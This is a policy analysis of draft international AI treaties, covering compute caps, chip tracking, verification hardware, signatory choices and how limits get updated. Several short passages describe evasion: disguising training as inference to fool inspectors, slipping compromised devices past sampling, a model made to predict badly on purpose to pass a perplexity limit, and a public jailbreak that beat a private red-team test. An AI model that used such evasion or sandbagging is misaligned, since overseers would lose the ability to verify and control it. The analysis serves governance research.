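| 10-fold | 18 hours | 0.02 of an H100 |

At the threefold rate, the permitted cluster would shrink to the equivalent of two to six home computers after three years, and one or two after four. Scher and colleagues foresee this, and they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is a large part of their case for restricting research. The lower rates in the table may be more accurate for such small clusters, because several of the biggest improvements help mainly in large runs. Even so, the cap can fall with the compute limit for only a few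 years before it reaches home computers.

The cap's memory limit should last better. The current wording of MIRI's draft limits an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in sixteen H100s, in addition to limiting its arithmetic. The cluster of 107 H20 chips described earlier would exceed the memory limit, though it passes a test of arithmetic alone. The draft also treats machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. This threshold is based on the assumption that training over slower links is impractical, but research on distributed training is weakening that assumption.

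### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a declared data centre. Under MIRI's draft, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

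This concentration is weakening slowly. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that China's own emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a few factories may dominate only for about as long as it would take to develop the necessary monitoring technology. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories for frontier chips will remain infeasible in the coming years, and that even later ones would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. If China joined the agreement, its factories would be open to inspectors like any others. The greater danger from a second supply chain is that a member could leave and keep making chips.

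### Telling training from inference

MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors at a declared data centre would need to tell whether its chips are doing this inference or forbidden training.

Training and inference usually differ in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software trained on such measurements identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the researchers tested it on operators who were not trying to fool it. In its survey, MIRI expects that a state could make training look more like inference by running it more slowly, and that this might only double the time. MIRI suggests a stronger check, in which inspectors see the code briefly, record how the approved work looks from outside, and later check that the chips' activity still matches. MIRI thinks this could be ready in under two years. Inspectors would need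 to see the code again whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work.

Inspectors could also physically limit the links between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers in text, which sends out little data, but it would struggle to train a model with other groups, which requires constantly exchanging large amounts. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, using slightly modified existing equipment. However, the limit might prevent the chips from generating images or video, and states would have to adjust it as developers learned to train with less communication.

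The difference between training and inference is fading. A model does inference when it makes attempts during reinforcement learning, and so does a teacher model when it produces training data. A data centre could therefore do much of the work of improving a model while its chips appeared only to run one.

If running an existing model became dangerous, inspectors would have to look at what it was doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automatic classifiers that would scan users' prompts and the models' output for forbidden research. It also proposes that inspectors review permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might reveal forbidden research done in secret. Both measures would expose far more private and commercial information than a power meter does.

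Baker and colleagues think that sensors and staff reports would probably miss small-scale use of a dangerous model, because a few people could run it and it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only features built into chips, and taps on the chips' connections, might catch it. If risk shifted from training to inference, inspectors would therefore have to rely on some of the tools that need the most development.

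### Devices in and beside the chips

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They describe two designs that would let a state prove its compliance while keeping its models secret. Both use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from data. The string does not reveal the data, but lets the owner prove later that the data have not changed.

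1. Equipment at the data centre produces commitments for the code, data and models that its chips use.
2. The owner sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which the parties have built and secured together.
3. The neutral centre checks that the data match the commitments and runs the agreed tests.
4. Only the results leave the centre.

For the first step, one design uses confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that lets two parties run an approved program on data that neither can see in full. The other uses special networking equipment that inspectors can examine. If either worked, it could ease China's objection to opening confidential models to outsiders. The British AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

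A related idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which an extra processor beside the AI chip checks its work, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. States could attach such devices to existing chips, but they would have to trust whoever made them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs design the device together, or that each bloc supply one of two processors in a device that locks itself if their outputs differ. Using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

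Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to test finished devices at random. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, testing one in every thousand devices would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. Algorithmic progress weakens this check too. After three years at the threefold rate, a cheat would need only about 37 compromised devices to reach the same ability in the same time, and the chance of detection would fall below 4%. Inspectors would have to test about one device in 37 to bring it back to 63%.

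Estimates of how long built-in security would take have barely changed. Scher and colleagues took their figure of two to five years from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, and wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since. In April 2026, Ansari also used estimates by Aarne and colleagues, with 18 months to four years for development and then four more years before enough chips had the new features. These estimates start from the beginning of a serious effort, so the time that has passed has not brought built-in security closer.

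### When the cryptography itself goes out of date

Cryptographic methods that experts trust can fail years later. Commitments usually calculate their short strings with a procedure called a hash function, and they are useful only if nobody can find two files that give the same string. Researchers published such pairs for the widely used hash function MD5 in 2004, and a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI did the same for SHA-1, another widely used hash function, in 2017. A large enough quantum computer could also break several common methods of signing and encrypting data, so the United States issued its first replacement standards in 2024.

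This history is a good reason not to build a treaty's checks around a single algorithm. The proposals use cryptography for several purposes, and the damage from a failure would depend on the purpose. Signatures let a chip prove its identity and location, so a broken signature scheme would let someone forge those reports. A broken commitment scheme would let an owner substitute false data for the real data. If encryption failed, rivals could read the secrets a state had submitted, including records they had copied earlier, and no later repair would make the exposed secrets secret again.

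Some designs would be hard to repair. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch whose circuits check only one kind of signature, with the keys in permanent memory. If that kind of signature failed, the owner would have to replace the chip. An inspector could more easily replace a device that sat beside the chip.

A draft treaty could therefore state what the cryptography must achieve and leave the choice of algorithms to an annex. It could also require two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that the failure of one would not disable the check. Equipment would need a way to switch algorithms without relying on the broken one, such as a visit from an inspector. The parties could also fall back on cameras and human inspectors during the change.

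MIRI's survey warns that highly capable AI could also defeat checks that people trust today, including cryptographic ones. A top-priority cyber operation by a leading state might now involve 1,000 people for several years. With AI systems as good as human experts, the survey suggests, that number might be closer to 100,000. Defenders could use AI too, but replacing hardware in millions of chips would take them much longer than replacing software.

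### What people can reveal

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and intelligence agencies already exist. Baker and colleagues consider these layers of verification the readiest, but can't say how well they would work. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is in charge. Harack and colleagues think that such sources are too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but that states could set them up quickly alongside other checks.

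These methods depend on secret projects needing many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, a small enough group to interview and monitor. But as small clusters become more dangerous, a secret project could use a smaller site, with fewer employees who might talk. According to MIRI's survey, AI systems may also take over research and engineering work relatively early, which could reduce staff further. Reports from staff will therefore probably become less useful.

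### What to build before a crisis

After Chernobyl, states adopted two conventions in five months. Few of the proposed checks could be ready that quickly.

| Measure | Estimated time to prepare | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspections of declared data centres | None, if states grant access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
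| Register of chips and their owners | Under a year | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Devices added to existing equipment | Several months to three years | Harack and colleagues; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New chips with built-in security | Two to eight years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; Ansari |

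A treaty adopted in a crisis would therefore have to begin with inspectors, cameras and declarations. MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't yet check until they can. This check will probably be the slowest to go out of date, since a chip without power can't train or run a model, whatever methods people invent. Tracking new chips should be the next slowest, as long as few factories can make them. Satellite searches and the cap on undeclared clusters will go out of date fastest, because both depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

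However, switching chips off will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and armies rely more on AI, and governments will be less willing to shut down the data centres that run it, even for a few months. Devices that let inspectors approve ordinary use would reduce the disruption, so they are worth developing before anyone needs them.

Some preparation would be useful even without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the United States could test inspections and location checks now to enforce its export rules. Governments could start registers of large chip holdings for the same purpose. MIRI's survey lists a jointly trusted data centre among the projects that need an early start, partly because the parties would have to agree that none of its hardware contained a hidden weakness.

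The easiest step may be to keep AI data centres away from secret military sites, which requires no new technology. Harack and colleagues and MIRI's survey both recommend this, because a government that puts its chips beside other secret equipment will find it much harder to let foreign inspectors in later. Each large data centre built near such a site makes the problem harder to undo.

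## Who would have to sign: changes in AI leadership and ownership of compute

Inspectors can check chips only in states that let them in, so verification also depends on which states have signed. The drafts differ on who signs. Miotti and Wasil's treaty could start with any two states. Scher and colleagues propose a council of the United States and China that could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Finke assumes that China and all 32 NATO members sign.

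MIRI's choice rests on two estimates that Scher and colleagues made in 2025. If the United States paused alone, they expected the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, they thought the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two would therefore give them time to persuade other countries to join. How much time is unclear, because catching up with today's best models is not the same as reaching superintelligence.

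### The gap between the United States and China

The six-month estimate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, however, describes a gap that "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the Stanford report also finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

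These findings conflict on whether a Chinese model has ever led. They conflict less on the size of the gap, because Epoch AI measures it in months and Stanford in points, and a lead of a few per cent can represent months of work. In early 2026, for example, the best closed models were 8 points, or about 5%, ahead of the best open-weight ones on Epoch AI's index, which amounted to a four-month lead.

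The newest Chinese models are closer. In October 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58). But companies often have stronger models that they haven't released. A government deciding whether to pause would want to know the gap between these unreleased models, which only the companies can measure.

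China is much further behind in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models.

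Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share lower still, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world total.

A drafter who chose members by compute alone would thus treat China as a minor party, although its models are only months behind. The chip shortage may still slow Chinese developers eventually. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. If China fell years behind, an American government would have less reason to accept it as an equal partner with a veto.

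### Companies and host countries

Treaties bind states, but companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that develop the models are often their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

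| Developer | Compute in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, over a quarter of the world's stock at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A treaty that put duties only on chip owners would miss the people who decide what to train on rented chips, so it needs duties for both.

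All these companies have American owners, so the United States could in principle bind them through its own law. But it would negotiate knowing less than they do. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

Data centres abroad are harder to cover. American cloud companies commonly build in other countries, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Chinese companies can rent computing capacity offshore. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how far ownership and location can differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Neither ownership nor location is enough to give a government control.

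Suppose the United States has signed an agreement, and an American company runs a data centre in a country that has not. A clause covering activities in members' territory would not apply to the data centre. A clause covering members' companies would apply wherever they operate, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. If the company sold the site to a local owner who rented the chips to anyone, neither clause would cover it, and the host country would have to join for the agreement to apply there.

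An agreement may also need to include countries that chips pass through, because inspectors following chips from the factory could lose track of them there. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

The chip factories are mostly outside both founding countries. Finke's list includes the Netherlands, where ASML builds its machines, but not Taiwan or South Korea, which make most of the advanced processors and memory. MIRI's council could admit states with such leverage. Admitting Taiwan would be awkward, because China claims it as its own territory. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

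### Models that anyone can download

A government can order a developer to add safeguards to a model or switch it off, but the order wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can also remove the safeguards the developer built in.

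Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) describe a test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help.

How much AI capability can no longer be recalled depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model reached an open model's score. Epoch AI's list *Open-weight models* gives the lag in general ability at two earlier dates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions.

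| Measured by | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 6 (Amazon's Ergo, the best American one) |

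Open models' lag on general ability has risen and fallen since 2024 but has not closed. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. Open models lag further on secret tests, which suggests that public tests overstate their ability, perhaps because developers can train on the questions. The cybersecurity figures are more relevant to an agreement meant to prevent AI-assisted attacks.

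So whenever an agreement took effect, anyone outside it could already have models about as good as the best closed ones of three to ten months earlier. This weakens MIRI's estimate that the third country is a couple of years behind. Scher and colleagues based that estimate on a comparison of countries' own models, but a state outside the agreement could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep training it without the 10^23 FLOP limit that would bind members. It would still need chips and experienced researchers to get further than the Americans and Chinese had, and few countries have enough of either. In the Epoch AI data that Poleg charts, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train leading models.

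Hardware limits offer some protection at first. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, the parameters take up 3,000 gigabytes, more than twice the memory that MIRI's draft allows an undeclared cluster. Even at half a byte each, they would not fit. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

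A shortage of chips may encourage companies to release their weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights lets such a company spread its model using other people's computers. China's signature would therefore do more to limit new open-weight releases than its share of compute implies.

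### What has changed since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* traces the leading open-weight models from Meta's Llama 2 to Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, then to Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and China's DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Someone drafting an agreement when Mixtral came out would have seen an apparent case for including France as a signatory, which would be hard to justify on the same grounds today, while the case for including China became much stronger within a year.

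Lists of companies would have gone out of date even faster. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI (now part of SpaceX) were all founded in 2023. OpenAI was already the best-known developer that year, but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the next two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A treaty should therefore define the companies it covers by what they do and put any names in an annex.

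The two leading states have stayed the same, and American ownership of compute has become more concentrated. But compute is growing so fast that a newcomer could rise quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate, it would be almost 16 times as large after three years. A country that started with 1% of the total and bought a tenth of all new chips would then have over 9%, close to China's present share.

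### Two founders or many members

Scher and colleagues want few founders because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent. Speed also matters when a crisis opens a window for agreement, and in 1963 three governments settled the partial test ban in ten days. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join eventually. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions and chip export controls against states that refused.

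The plan depends on those controls holding, and the smuggling into China shows how much gets through even under strict rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI's plan, because China was the buyer then but would help enforce the rules under the agreement. Countries hosting data centres would also have to obey limits they had no part in writing, and could demand a lot in return.

If the agreement included states that host or supply compute, and possible newcomers, from the start, it would be more likely to still cover the right states after AI leadership or ownership of compute changed. But it would take longer to negotiate. The risk of delay is greatest if the treaty can't enter into force until every important state has ratified it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because some of them, including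 the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

Drafters could set criteria for which states must ratify instead of naming them, which would also avoid the trouble that fixed alliance groups caused in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. But a treaty that took effect once states with 80% of the world's compute had ratified could start without China, which has about 10%. A second condition could require ratification by any state whose developers are within a year of the best models.

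The right number of signatories also depends on the rule. A limit on very large training runs needs only the few states where such runs are possible. Rules on tracing chips or running models need many more, since people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and downloaded copies of models work anywhere. An agreement could let two or three founding states start the training limits and let other states join for the remaining rules.

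*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together and pull ahead while they can. If they did, the institutions in place when a crisis came would not include China, and China would have good reason to distrust an agreement built on them.

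## The updating clauses of AI drafts, tested on four changes

Any agreement that relies on a compute limit will eventually have to change it, and the published drafts differ widely on who can do so. Under Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty, all the parties set new limits at a yearly meeting. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, technical officials set them, but the United States and China can each overrule those officials. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website uses majority votes.

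### Who can change the numbers

Miotti and Wasil call their thresholds imperfect proxies and expect dangerous systems to need less computing power over time. Under their treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva a year after it took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The treaty sets no voting rule for these meetings, so under the usual law of treaties a lower threshold would probably bind only the states that accepted it. An international agency, which the parties would first have to negotiate, would later take over adjusting the thresholds. It could even lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

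In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body handles routine changes to the compute thresholds, the permitted size of undeclared chip clusters and the methods of inspection. Either member of the Executive Council, the United States or China, can veto a change. The draft is unclear about whether a change takes effect if one of the two governments doesn't respond. Under Article III the body proposes changes, so the change would be stuck, but under Article XIV the body makes changes subject to the veto, so it would take effect.

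If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the body, may also act alone to immediately change a compute threshold, the cluster size or the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it.

The United States and China can also amend the treaty itself. Other parties may recommend amendments, but any amendment the two governments agreed on would take effect for every party.

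The version on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the Director-General the same thirty-day power, but the council that decides afterwards has 15 members. They try to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could set a new limit for everyone, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto.

Amending that version is much harder. Under its *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support a proposal before anyone formally considers it, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the proposal, it is accepted if no party objects within 90 days, the same rule the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for changes to its schedules.

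| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a threshold | Yearly conference, no voting rule | Majority of a 15-member council | Technical body, with a veto for the United States and China |
| Emergency change | None | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| Amending the treaty | No clause | All parties, with silence as consent if the council recommends it | The United States and China together |
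| General review | Every year | Every three years | Every three years |

### Framework conventions

Some proposals avoid fixing numbers at the start by following the framework model of the ozone and climate treaties. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, proposed such a convention in 2024 to cover AI's global risks and the sharing of its benefits, with protocols on the most urgent risks to follow quickly. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas doubt that a framework alone would be enough, and want states to agree on some specific rules along with it.

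The idea reached the United Nations in September 2026, when Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and asked instead for clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, testing before deployment, and possibly an international body to set technical standards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework. That week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in favour of binding government oversight of the most advanced models.

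One AI treaty of this general type already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets out principles such as transparency and accountability. It contains no compute threshold, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. China did not take part in negotiating it.

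A text like this can hardly go out of date, because its principles apply to any AI system, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous one. It does provide for a regular conference of the parties, which would save some time if governments later wanted to add limits.

### Limits on ability

AI companies have recently proposed limits of another kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accepts that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In a commentary, Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold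 of ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal asks AI laboratories to agree on these limits with one another.

The limits could rest partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

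perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first piece of text, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on through all n pieces. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute because better training methods don't weaken it. If those methods let a developer reach a given perplexity with a third of the compute, a compute limit becomes three times weaker. Ho and colleagues also used perplexity to measure algorithmic progress.

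Using perplexity also has disadvantages. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and using more compute at inference doesn't change perplexity. A developer can estimate perplexity in advance from smaller runs, but an inspector can confirm it only by testing the model on texts that the developer hasn't trained on. A developer that wanted to pass could also make the model predict badly on purpose. Governments would therefore need access to the models, which China now refuses to allow.

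Downes considers the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if someone other than the developer judges the safeguards, but the two principles leave open who that would be. They also leave open what happens when the judges disagree, which an updating clause has to settle.

### Loosening the limits and leaving

OpenAI's limits would rise as safeguards improve, and treaty drafters also have to plan for limits that rise this way. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for a stated condition for raising a compute limit, and "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement permanently. None of the earlier agreements in Finke's survey, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, specified achievements that would end it entirely. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave before the goal was reached.

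Finke judges seven kinds of condition by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition is met. The other two are how much sovereignty states keep and whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

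| Condition for loosening or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member leaves after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
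| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety scores best on accuracy, but it is hard to define. One possible condition is that a capable model withstands people who try to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the test to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An agreement that loosened its limits after the private test would have acted too early. Incident counts can be manipulated, since someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately.

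The fixed period that Finke recommends is therefore five years, and the new organisation's conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would have to accept the conditions together. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They expect the halt to last until conditions are safer, perhaps for decades, and suggest similar tests, such as years of proven success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

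The two proposals also differ on how quickly a member may leave. Finke's four-month notice period matches the time an outsider would need to build a leading data centre. Finke assumes the limit allows roughly what one leading American data centre contributes to a large training run, and warns that four months would be too long if smaller sites were enough. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. Ten thousand H100s could reach it in little more than a day, and an outsider may already own that many. By Finke's reasoning, such a limit would require a notice period much shorter than four months, which would make it easy for any member to leave on a pretext.

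Scher and colleagues at MIRI require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. A departing state must also hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the remaining members may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. So a state could not use withdrawal to catch up with a rival. The longer notice makes sense because MIRI expects members to stop a dangerous outsider, by force if necessary, whereas Finke expects them to leave the agreement and stay ahead of the outsider. But the handover would be hard to enforce against a major power determined to leave.

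### Three years of threefold gains

In the first test, progress continues steadily at the threefold rate for three years after an agreement takes effect, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 to stay equally strict.

The yearly meetings that Miotti and Wasil propose are frequent enough. Three meetings could each cut the limit to a third of its previous level, and developers would gain at most a factor of three between meetings. The difficulty is getting every party to accept each cut.

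MIRI's Technical Body can act at any time. It wouldn't need the emergency power, because training becomes only about 9% more efficient in thirty days at this rate. But it would have to change several numbers together. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models would fall to about 3.7 × 10^21. After a little over two years, it would drop below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, so some training would be illegal although nobody had to report it. The monitoring threshold would have to fall as well, to about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could reach in under seven hours. The draft has no rule linking these numbers, so a hurried council could lower one and forget the others. A simple clause that expressed each as a fraction of the main limit would prevent this.

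If MIRI's restrictions on research worked well, all of this would happen more slowly. A conference every three years is too infrequent to be the main safeguard at this speed, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

None of these procedures operates before the treaty is in force. If governments adopted the 2023 text unchanged at the end of 2028, its limit would be five years old and, at the threefold annual rate, about 243 times too high. The first review would come a year later. Drafters could avoid this by attaching a date to the limit and a formula for lowering it, or by leaving a blank that the parties must fill in when they sign.

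A framework convention would contain no number to correct, but it also wouldn't set a limit until states agreed on a protocol. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from convention to protocol. At the threefold annual rate, developers would by then get about 16 times as much out of the same compute.

### A method that needs little compute

The second test is a hypothetical sudden change in which researchers find a way to build a dangerous system with 10^21 FLOP, perhaps by a different approach from today's. That is a tenth of the amount at which monitoring under MIRI's draft starts.

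MIRI's draft bans superintelligence "by any means", and its research restrictions also cover other approaches to AI. The Director-General could widen those restrictions the same day. The thirty-day power is most useful here, because a council that had to meet and study the method first might lose weeks while others copied it.

The list of approved techniques for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help even if officials did nothing, because a new method is forbidden in that range until they add it. Under a compute threshold, a new method is allowed until officials lower the number. This is why lists of permitted methods age better than lists of forbidden ones. However, they would also hold back harmless ideas, and this list doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, where this method would work.

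Officials might not hear of the method. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models from declared training runs to see whether the limits need revising, but nobody has to declare a run below 10^22 FLOP. Testing a sample of the small models that developers publish would close part of this gap without requiring them to report anything new, though it would miss models kept secret.

The wording of Miotti and Wasil's text handles the change better than its crude compute thresholds alone would. It bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, and its thresholds are based on compute only "initially", so the parties could choose a different measure. But it restricts no research and provides for no inspectors at the start. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust if an approach using far less compute succeeded. New wording can extend the ban to such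 an approach within a day, but it can't make the work detectable from outside.

### A third state at the frontier

Suppose next that a third country catches up with the United States and China. If it is outside MIRI's agreement, it faces the draft's sanctions and possibly an attack. If it has joined, it has to follow rules that the other two write and can change without its consent. The council may invite it to discussions, where it can speak but not vote.

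The two founders can admit a new AI power to the council, but both must agree, and the draft doesn't say when a state qualifies. One founder might refuse because the newcomer is the other's ally. So a country that expects to become an AI power has reason to stay out of the agreement until it knows whether it will get a seat, especially since it would have to give up its chips to leave.

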